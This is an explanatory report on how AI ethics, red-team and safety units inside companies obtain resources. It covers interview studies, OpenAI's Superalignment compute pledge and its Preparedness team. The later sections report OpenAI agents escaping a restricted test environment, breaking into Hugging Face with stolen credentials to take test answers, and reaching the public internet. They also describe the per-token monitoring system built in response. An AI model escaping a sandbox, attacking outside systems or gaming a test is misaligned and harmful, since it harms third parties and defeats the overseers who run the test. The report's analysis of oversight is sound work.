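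Their value to their employers therefore depended largely on scandals that might not happen again. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that a company may begin to discuss ethics only once it is confident of its long-term survival. An engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". But companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so outsiders may never hear of an ethics owner's greatest successes.

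*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. All did some work on "responsible AI", which includes checking models for bias and other harms. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered their time on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were close to deployment. Unlike Niskanen's bureau, which offers its work in exchange for a budget, these volunteers did the work before getting a budget, if they got one at all.

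Most interviewees named the lack of good measures as one of their biggest problems, and some considered misleading measures an even greater threat. To get support, interviewees argued that fixing a problem before launch is cheaper than fixing it afterwards, or asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied how ethics staff persuade people they have no authority over. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, including four machine-learning workers outside responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and workshops in 2022. They describe the ethics staff as entrepreneurs for a cause who win over colleagues one at a time.

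Most product teams were friendly but said they had no time before launch. The staff also lost allies when companies reorganised. One intern had three bosses in three months. His team was supposed to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence of this, and the company's data systems made it hard to produce.

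A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in his division's algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are too few to estimate how common this is, but a team that product managers have never heard of will have trouble influencing products.

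### Red teams

A red team attacks a system to find its faults, and a blue team defends it. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did this kind of work on generative AI or worked closely with it. Five were university researchers, and more than half of the 17 had less than a year's experience.

Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had finished the software, and four described red teaming just before release. Serious findings are expensive to address at that stage. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another had helped break into a weather prediction system and pause its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture, and furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop.

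Some testing mostly served to satisfy regulators. An outside expert tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat words from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive keywords. An interviewee at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety because regulators were then unlikely to single it out.

The keyword list may well be unnecessary, but the same expert also described a gap in testing. His manager told the red team to be imaginative and avoid attacks already documented online, because engineers would have fixed them. If the engineers hadn't, or if a later change had undone the fix, nobody would notice. The team could be spending too much time on a regulator's list and too little on old attacks that still worked.

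Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. But their interviewees reported team sizes from four to 50, and a ratio of six to 17 isn't in itself a shortage, because attackers need only one weakness while defenders have to deal with all of them. Better tools can also make up for a lack of people. One red teamer used ChatGPT to rewrite pieces of misinformation in many versions. His team adopted the method and then began to lead the exercises, which the blue team had led before.

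Ren and colleagues have weaker evidence about compute. They conclude that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders use scarce processors to make models more capable and neglect safety testing. This is plausible, but their only testimony for it comes from the interviewee at the e-commerce company, who was comparing Microsoft and Baidu with other firms from the outside.

### Decoupling and symbolic structures

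The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the classic version of the theory of decoupling in 1977. In their account, organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate to outsiders but avoid inspecting daily practice closely. For example, a school principal may announce a new teaching policy but seldom visit classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added another form of decoupling, means-ends decoupling, in which staff carry out a policy that has little connection with its supposed goal. They expected this to be more common where outcomes are hard to measure.

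Much in the interviews fits these theories. Outside pressure created many of the jobs, and the director who never consulted his fairness team illustrates a gap between policy and practice. The keyword testing fits Bromley and Powell's version, since the testers did their work but the list determined what counted as harm.

Ali and colleagues found ethics staff under pressure to produce numbers. This fits badly with one of Meyer and Rowan's expectations, that managers would avoid measuring what the teams achieved if the teams were only for show. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked whether the target was 80 or 85 percent. Some of them probably wanted to help and needed a clear instruction. In other cases, the demand for proof may have been a polite way to refuse, as it seems to have been when the intern had to prove a financial loss without the necessary data.

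In the weather case, a red team found an expensive flaw, and the leaders stopped the tests instead of addressing it. But only the tester's account is available, and the leaders may have had reasons he didn't know about.

The opposite outcome, in which a company drops a product, is also hard to interpret. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed the literature on abandoned AI systems and analysed cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They found organisations often abandon such systems for reasons unrelated to ethics. Possible reasons they list include high costs, poor data and customers who don't want the product. A cancelled product is therefore evidence of an ethics team's influence only if someone can trace the decision to the team's objection.

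Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied a similar problem in US civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do. In a 1992 article based on a survey of 346 organisations, she argued that many responded with visible symbols of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written rules. She called these symbolic structures but thought they could become more than symbolic, because the people in such an office can become a lobby for its official purpose. The volunteers whose investigations led to full-time teams acted much like this lobby, but they started before there was an office.

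Edelman and two colleagues also found that writers in journals for lawyers and personnel managers had exaggerated the vague threat of lawsuits for wrongful dismissal, which made employers more dependent on the two professions' advice. Niskanen suspected bureaus of something similar. An ethics specialist who asks what ProPublica might find could exaggerate in the same way, but the interviews don't show how often anyone did.

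Vague rules help some specialists inside companies but not others. Rakova and colleagues cite research on privacy officers, who gained power because the law was ambiguous and companies had to rely on their judgement. AI ethics staff, by contrast, told Ali and colleagues that unclear law made it harder to win support, and they wanted rules with financial penalties. A likely explanation is that legal uncertainty makes an adviser valuable only when companies fear penalties for breaking the law. Companies already feared them under privacy law, whereas few laws on AI fairness existed yet.

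### The cuts of 2022–23

Soon after these interviews, several large companies closed or shrank their ethics teams. In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, The Wall Street Journal reported. In November 2023 Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI.

Twitter cut about half of its staff in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. The cuts included nearly all of the team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. Rumman Chowdhury, who had earlier written with Rakova, led that team.

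Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. According to the newsletter Platformer, a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and Microsoft laid off the remaining members in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. An executive had told the team that top managers were pressing to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

Twitter and Microsoft were also cutting other jobs, but they cut these teams much more heavily. Twitter lost half its staff and nearly all of its ethics team, while Microsoft cut less than 5 percent of its workforce and the whole of this ethics team. News reports are more likely to cover closures than teams that survive, so these cases don't show what happened to ethics staff across the industry. Still, three rich companies were able to refuse to fund such teams at all, which is hard to reconcile with Niskanen's idea of a powerful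 bureau.

The Microsoft case fits decoupling fairly well. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote rules and principles, and closed the team that helped product designers apply them. Microsoft said it was still investing in responsible AI and had people working on it in its product teams. If so, it may have moved the practical work instead of ending it, but confirming this would require knowing what those people did when a launch was at stake.

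### What the specialists want

The specialists in these studies mostly wanted recognition, access and allies rather than bigger budgets. They wanted credit for their work in performance reviews that rewarded revenue and launches, access to products early enough to change them, and managers who could protect them. Some also worried about keeping their jobs. A worker who had started his company's AI ethics programme left because he might have to become a whistleblower and had no protection. This resembles bureau shaping more than budget maximising, although many red teamers were given the dull and distressing work that a bureau-shaper would hand to someone else.

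This evidence comes mostly from the specialists themselves, who have reasons to describe their work as important and undervalued. Ali and colleagues told interviewees that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which probably made complaints more likely. All the research groups except Metcalf and colleagues say they found some interviewees through earlier ones, who may have recommended people with similar views.

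Some of the researchers also had ties to industry. One of Ali's co-authors worked at Google, Rakova and two of her co-authors worked at Accenture or Spotify, and Metcalf co-founded the consulting firm Ethical Resolve, according to Stanford HAI.

The bias could also run the other way, because many people declined to talk to Ali and colleagues, citing non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and the interviews may have missed the worst cases of requests being refused. None of the studies compares what teams requested with what they received, and hardly any of the interviewees were managers who had turned a request down.

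The largest request in this research was for authority. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop for people from companies, universities, government and civil society. Several groups proposed giving employees, committees and board members a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. Such a veto adds almost nothing to a safety unit's budget but could cost the company a great deal in cancelled or delayed products. A committee that bears none of this cost might use its veto too often, just as a product manager who bears none of the public harm might launch too early. If these specialists ask for more than they need, they are more likely to ask for too much authority than too much money.

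Ethics staff usually asked for money to deal with a particular problem, such as the need to collect a new dataset, relabel an old one or find people to run a fairness evaluation. If the company had set nothing aside for this, they sometimes asked the product team to pay out of its own budget. How much they had to ask for depended partly on when they became involved. A specialist may be able to prevent a problem at the design stage by talking to the team, but once the team has trained the model, fixing the same problem may require new data, more compute and a delayed launch. So a manager who keeps specialists out until the end may receive larger requests from them and conclude that they always ask for too much.

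## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its 20% of compute

Ethics staff who wanted to relabel a dataset sometimes had to ask a product team to pay for it. By contrast, in July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, seemed to offer safety researchers a fifth of its compute to spend on one problem. Less than a year later it closed the team it had created for that problem, and insiders said the team had never received the compute.

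### The announcement

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). At the time, developers trained models such as ChatGPT largely by having people rate their answers. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may not be able to judge the work of a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than humans. The new Superalignment team had four years to find other ways of making such systems do what people intend.

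The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote the announcement. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a board member, and Leike was its head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on aligning more capable systems. They would test their methods by deliberately training some misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the misalignment.

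In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that after two years the team should know which techniques to use, and after three it should have mostly finished the automated researcher. He also said the team had tried using GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for alignment research and had not found it very useful.

OpenAI promised its superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It called the Superalignment team its main basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

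### The refused requests

The main account of what happened next is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never got anything close to 20 percent. It received a much smaller share of the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

Between these reviews, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, which was extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Kahn's sources said that executives routinely rejected the team's applications. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

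In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after this, because nobody left on it had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had trouble from the start. If so, Altman's firing and its aftermath can't fully explain the refusals.

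Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been team members who resented losing an argument. But they also had a reason to keep quiet, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. And Leike made the central complaint under his own name.

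Kahn's sources did not say exactly how much compute the team received. The New Yorker's 2026 profile of Altman gives figures, but The Decoder's report on it, *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, doesn't repeat them. The arithmetic below doesn't depend on the exact figures. Sutskever testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But the suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so any evidence about one team's compute would have been incidental.

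### A share of what?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Leike had partly explained the promise in August 2023, when he told Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "secured to date" covered the compute OpenAI already had and whatever it had ordered. The promise was therefore a share of a fixed amount, which would shrink relative to OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more. Many people understood it differently. The South China Morning Post, for example, wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases.

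Suppose, for illustration, that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total capacity is 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the next four years. The table shows the share of each year's compute that alignment research would receive under four interpretations of the promise.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
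| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units in all, 17 of them in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20% of all compute every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The most generous reading provides 40 times as much compute as the least generous. In this example, promising 5 percent of all compute every year would have provided 200 units, ten times the least generous reading, even though it would have sounded far more modest than 20 percent.

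OpenAI also changed its description of who would receive the compute. In July 2024 a group of senators asked whether the company would keep its promise, as ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* reported. OpenAI replied that it would and described the promise as a commitment to safety-related research "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote on X, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the company had committed at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company".

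He had a point about the team. Leike had told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", since another team might be better at running a method at large scale. But the problem was aligning superintelligence, and the 2023 announcement had described making ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work. If OpenAI may count that work too, it could meet the target partly by relabelling what it already does. Altman's post also dropped the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger than the original.

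A sponsor can keep a promise this loose by giving up very little. In the example, OpenAI could give alignment research nothing for three years and then provide all 20 units in the fourth, which would take 0.7 percent of that year's compute. Nobody could call the promise broken before July 2027, when the four years end. Even then, outsiders could judge it only if they knew how much compute OpenAI had secured in 2023 and how much it had since used for alignment, and OpenAI has not committed to letting anyone check.

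OpenAI benefited from the commitment immediately. The announcement was also a recruitment advertisement, and Leike promoted it by posting that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. He told Wiblin that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the commitment, which he took as a sign that the company was serious, but nobody could force OpenAI to keep it either. The commitment eventually brought OpenAI bad publicity and awkward questions from the Senate, and the company would probably have done better to promise less and deliver it.

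An unrelated 20 percent figure appeared in news about OpenAI in 2026. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI needs extra compute to monitor its models, equal to 20 percent of the compute it is monitoring.

### How researchers get compute

Researchers outside safety also have to ask for compute at OpenAI. In February 2026 the Financial Times interviewed ten current and former employees for an article that also ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas.

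Even senior researchers did not always get the resources they wanted. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data. People close to him said leaders rejected his requests for compute and staff. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly disagreed with his approach and thought the existing type of model was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026.

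Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research. He said such research took up most of the company's compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be true if most of that research is on language models. But compute is scarce, and the company's president said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* in April 2026 that it would not have enough even for its top two priorities.

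OpenAI's researchers are in no position to make the all-or-nothing offer that Niskanen's bureau could make to its sponsor. The executives see every team's request for compute, can cut any request to any size, and can change their minds three months later. Almost the only all-or-nothing offer a researcher can make is a threat to resign, and OpenAI closed Leike's team when he resigned.

This arrangement can still produce inflated requests. If executives usually grant half of what researchers ask for, a team that needs 10 units of compute will learn to ask for 20, because an honest request for 10 would get it only 5. If a test needs 10 units to give a clear answer, 5 may not give one, so cutting every request a little can waste more compute than granting some in full and refusing others.

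The 2026 reporting also makes the Superalignment refusals look less like hostility to safety, because executives refused many researchers whose work did not promise a better chatbot soon. But the 20 percent pledge was meant to spare alignment research from this competition, and Kahn's account suggests that it did not.

### Compute or delay

Some requests cost a developer much more than others. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, giving 5 percent to a safety team costs $500 million. Delaying a new model by three and a half days would cost the same if the model would earn $1 billion a week, a figure Leike used in conversation with Filan while calling it crazy. The developer would recover some of that revenue later but could lose the rest to rivals.

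This suggests a bargain that suits both sides. Giving up 5 percent of their compute slows the people building new models a little, which they mind much less than a safety review that postpones their launch. For the safety team, 5 percent of a frontier developer's compute is an enormous amount, so the team could accept it, hire good researchers and not try to delay releases.

Good alignment research is worth having even if the company pays for it to look responsible, and other developers can use whatever the company publishes. Critics could still object that a safety team that never delays anything helps the company look responsible without constraining it. That objection is serious if the team's work is poor or nobody uses it.

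Compute can also make later delays shorter. Leike described to Filan a hypothetical company with a valuable model that is probably safe. The company waits a week because some experts are still worried. Their tests are inconclusive, so they ask for another week, and then another, while commercial pressure mounts. Leike wanted to avoid this by getting much better at measuring whether a model is aligned, and that research needs compute.

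The Superalignment team was unlikely to delay anything, because it worked on problems that OpenAI didn't have yet. Other teams, with more than a hundred people by Leike's estimate, aligned the models the company was selling. The team's closure therefore doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated a request to postpone a launch. But executives refused the team compute even though it wasn't asking for time, so a safety team can also be denied what is supposedly easier to grant than a delay.

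Developers do sometimes delay training. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic said its decision was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI's pause followed a series of security incidents, so it may be better evidence of how incidents change executives' minds than of safety staff's influence.

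### Did the team need 20 percent?

OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why it chose 20 percent rather than 5 or 40. Leike gave Wiblin a general argument for wanting a lot of compute. Most of the big advances in AI over the previous decade had come from running fairly simple ideas at large scale, and he expected this to be partly true of alignment. AI assistants that help people evaluate a model's work do better with more compute, and automated interpretability, which uses one AI model to explain what is happening inside another, might too. An automated alignment researcher could use almost any amount of compute.

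In the same interview, he said that no existing method was ready to "just be run at scale", so the team probably could not have used 20 percent of OpenAI's compute well in its first year. He also defended the figure as much more than a threefold increase over what OpenAI had spent on alignment before. That comparison shows how much the effort would grow but not how much compute it needed.

On Leike's timetable, the team would have needed the compute late, once it had methods worth scaling up, so a promise that delivers most of it in the fourth year is more reasonable than it looks. But the models that needed aligning would also have grown by then. In the example, delivering 17 units in the fourth year would give the automated researcher only 0.6 percent of OpenAI's compute, just when the plan required vast amounts. The pledge may therefore have offered more than the team could use at the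 start and, on the narrow reading, too little at the end.

The refusals may still have been wrong, because the team had far less than 20 percent when executives turned down its requests. It could do some research with the compute it had, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn doesn't describe those ideas, and without knowing what an experiment would have tested and how much compute it needed, outsiders can't judge how much the refusals set back the team's research.

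The executives may also have doubted the value of this kind of research. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones. According to The Decoder, Altman later told The New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety. If the executives thought the team was working on the wrong problem, they would probably have refused even a modest request.

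Leike had told Wiblin that if the team used up its 20 percent and had a good plan for using more, he was fairly confident he could make a strong case for more compute. He never got to test this, because OpenAI closed the team more than a year before the date by which he had hoped to know which methods to scale up.

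## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the spending that followed the 2026 incidents

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 but kept its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could help cause a catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reportedly broke up that team too. By then, its AI agents had broken into another company, and executives were moving compute to safety work on a scale that OpenAI's safety teams had rarely seen.

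### The team and its heads

*OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI* (Roth, 2023) reported the Preparedness team's creation in October 2023 and listed nuclear threats among its subjects. In December, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company tracks and guards against catastrophic risks. The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

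Three people have led the team, none of them for a full year. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, from the post to a job on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

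In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's subjects, such as biological risks and cyberattacks, and that Scandinaro now studied AI that improves itself. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* added that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests".

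OpenAI denied the report. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that the Preparedness team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement but differ on whether specialists spread across several teams still count as one team if they have the same boss.

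OpenAI's commercial leaders were leaving too, so the short tenures don't prove that the company was hostile to safety. The Next Web cites a count of 12 executive departures in 2026. One was Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, phoned her eight months into the job to tell her that her time there was ending. In an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*, Brockman said that the departures were not "atypical" and that OpenAI's got more attention than other companies'. But a safety unit depends on its head to argue for resources, and a head who leaves within months has little time to secure them.

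### What changed after the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had been testing how well these agents could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to restrict their internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, got out of the environment, and used stolen credentials to take the answers to the test from Hugging Face.

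OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided workload by workload which could resume. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments and removed shared services that might have security holes.

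OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the break-in, it had mainly monitored the models its own staff were using and its largest training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. In the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

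OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to get an output, rather than training it. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, also needs a lot of inference because the model has to attempt the tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

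In late September Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He probably meant that share of the company's total compute, but he could have meant that share of its training compute, which would be a smaller amount.

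| Figure | A share of what | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, promised in July 2023 | Compute OpenAI had secured by that date | Research on aligning superintelligence, over four years |
| About 20%, August 2026 (OpenAI) | Inference compute on the runs it monitors | Monitoring those runs |
| 5–10%, September 2026 (Newsroom America) | OpenAI's "computing resources", previously used for training | All safety work that gained from the shift, including monitoring |

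Nobody should add the two 2026 figures together, because Chen's already includes monitoring. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute, and a fraction m of it goes to inference that the new system monitors. Monitoring then costs

0.2 × m × 100 = 20m units.

If m is a quarter, monitoring takes 5 units, and if m is a half, it takes 10. Between those values, monitoring alone could use up everything Chen described. If m is a tenth, monitoring takes 2 units and leaves 3 to 8 for other safety work, such as alignment research. OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of its compute that the system monitors, so we can't tell from Chen's figure whether alignment researchers gained anything.

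### The pauses

Each of OpenAI's pauses stopped something different, which also makes them easy to overestimate. In August the company paused RL training for two weeks, but only for its latest models intended for deployment. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards with smaller runs. Many workloads involving Astra, its next model, also remained paused until they met new security standards. In September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after agents in another test reached the public internet. It also cancelled the release of a later version of Astra. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that OpenAI had found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions.

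None of these decisions took existing products off the market. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either. A pause can cost the company less than it seems if researchers can use the idle chips for other work, but much more if a rival releases a better model first. Chen said OpenAI would not fall far behind the frontier, so the executives seem willing to give safety work more time only while rivals are not far ahead.

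Still, these were large concessions by the standards of the safety units in this report. For several weeks OpenAI gave up some compute and a lot of research time, which sponsors are usually even more reluctant to give up than compute.

### Who decided, and why then

OpenAI's senior leaders made these decisions. Brockman said in September that deciding who gets compute was the hardest problem at the company. According to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), he said he left decisions about research compute to "Mark or Jakub", meaning Chen and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Those two could move 5 percent of the company's compute to safety in a few weeks, while a head of Preparedness could only have asked them to do so.

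According to Newsroom America, the New York Times reported that employees had warned executives, including Brockman, months before the break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during training. If this is right, it fits the prediction that sponsors refuse or ignore what safety staff need, not Niskanen's picture of a sponsor who pays almost whatever the bureau asks.

But the warnings could seem more convincing in hindsight than they did at the time. Executives at a large company hear many warnings, and journalists have little reason to write about those that came to nothing. OpenAI could have had a sensible way of choosing which warnings to act on and still have been wrong about these. It is also unclear from the reports whether the employees belonged to the Preparedness team or asked for a specific amount of compute.

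The break-in also gave executives proof that their models could find a way out of a test environment and would attack a real company to pass a test. It was reasonable to spend more in response. But the models had been just as dangerous a month earlier, so OpenAI had probably needed the monitoring all along. The executives' estimate of the danger changed in July, as did the amount of blame they would face if it happened again. One purpose of a unit like Preparedness is to correct that estimate before an accident happens.

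On 7 August, internal tests suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and kept much of the work on the model paused, even though, as Constantin noted, Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. This was an expensive response to a test result, and one would not expect it from a company that keeps its safety rules for show. The Framework helped to move resources even after OpenAI had reportedly split up the team behind it. But the tests came less than a month after the break-in, and nobody can say whether OpenAI would have responded the same way to the same result in May.

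Most of the new resources went to engineering, including isolated environments, security logs and monitoring systems. Rae and Provan would call this physical safety work, because it changes the conditions under which people work. Engineering is also easier to check than a forecast of catastrophic risk, and executives may have favoured it for that reason rather than to look busy. But they risk paying to prevent a repeat of the last accident while neglecting dangers that have not yet caused one. Better network isolation, for example, does nothing to improve tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

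The money for monitoring may last longer than the 2023 pledge did. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. If it triples the number of such runs, the compute for monitoring roughly triples too, without anyone having to ask, whereas the pledge was for a fixed amount. However, the people who made the rule can also relax it, and a long period without break-ins would give them an excuse.

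### Did spreading the work make it stronger?

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reported break-up of the Preparedness team. The Next Web points out that warnings from a central risk team can end up recorded and then ignored, because its members are not the people building the models. Moving the specialists closer to the engineers makes their analysis easier to act on, and many security departments have reorganised this way. The August slowdown also came after the break-up, so OpenAI could evidently still hold back a model.

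The timing gives this argument little support, though. The new arrangement was about a week old when OpenAI judged that Astra might be critical, and the tests and the threshold came from the old one. OpenAI was also already spreading the work in April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared it and that a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over all governance. The gap in monitoring was still there more than a year later. This suggests that sharing the work isn't enough to make executives act, although OpenAI might reply that the specialists and engineers were still too separate.

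Reporting lines matter more than where people sit. If the manager of a product team decides the biological risk specialist's pay and promotion, a finding that delays the product will hurt both. OpenAI says the research leaders report to Jain instead, which should protect them somewhat. But The Next Web also reports that OpenAI folded its safety organisation back into research in July, and that its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. Jain's independence therefore depends partly on people whose main job is to build better models.

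Splitting up the work also makes it harder to tell whether it gets enough resources. A team with a head and a budget can make one request, and a refusal leaves a record that a board or a journalist can find. When each specialist asks a different manager for a little more compute, the refusals are small and nobody adds them up. Jain could remove most of this objection by collecting the requests and presenting them together, and the new structure may then be the better one.

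### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. According to long extracts in the newsletter thezvi, he thought the company's culture was the main problem. He said OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch, confident that it could solve problems as they came up.

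He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Hiring such people would be a modest request for a company of OpenAI's size, but the slow planning he associated with those industries would cost far more.

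Robinson also told The New York Times, unusually for a safety specialist, that the trouble with alignment was not a lack of resources or effort but that "we don't know how". If he is right, doubling the alignment budget might reduce the danger very little, and a team that demanded this would be asking for more than it needs. But the same argument strengthens the case for delay, because a company that doesn't know how to make a more capable model safe can avoid the danger by not building it yet. More money for research could still be worthwhile if it helped someone learn how to align models.

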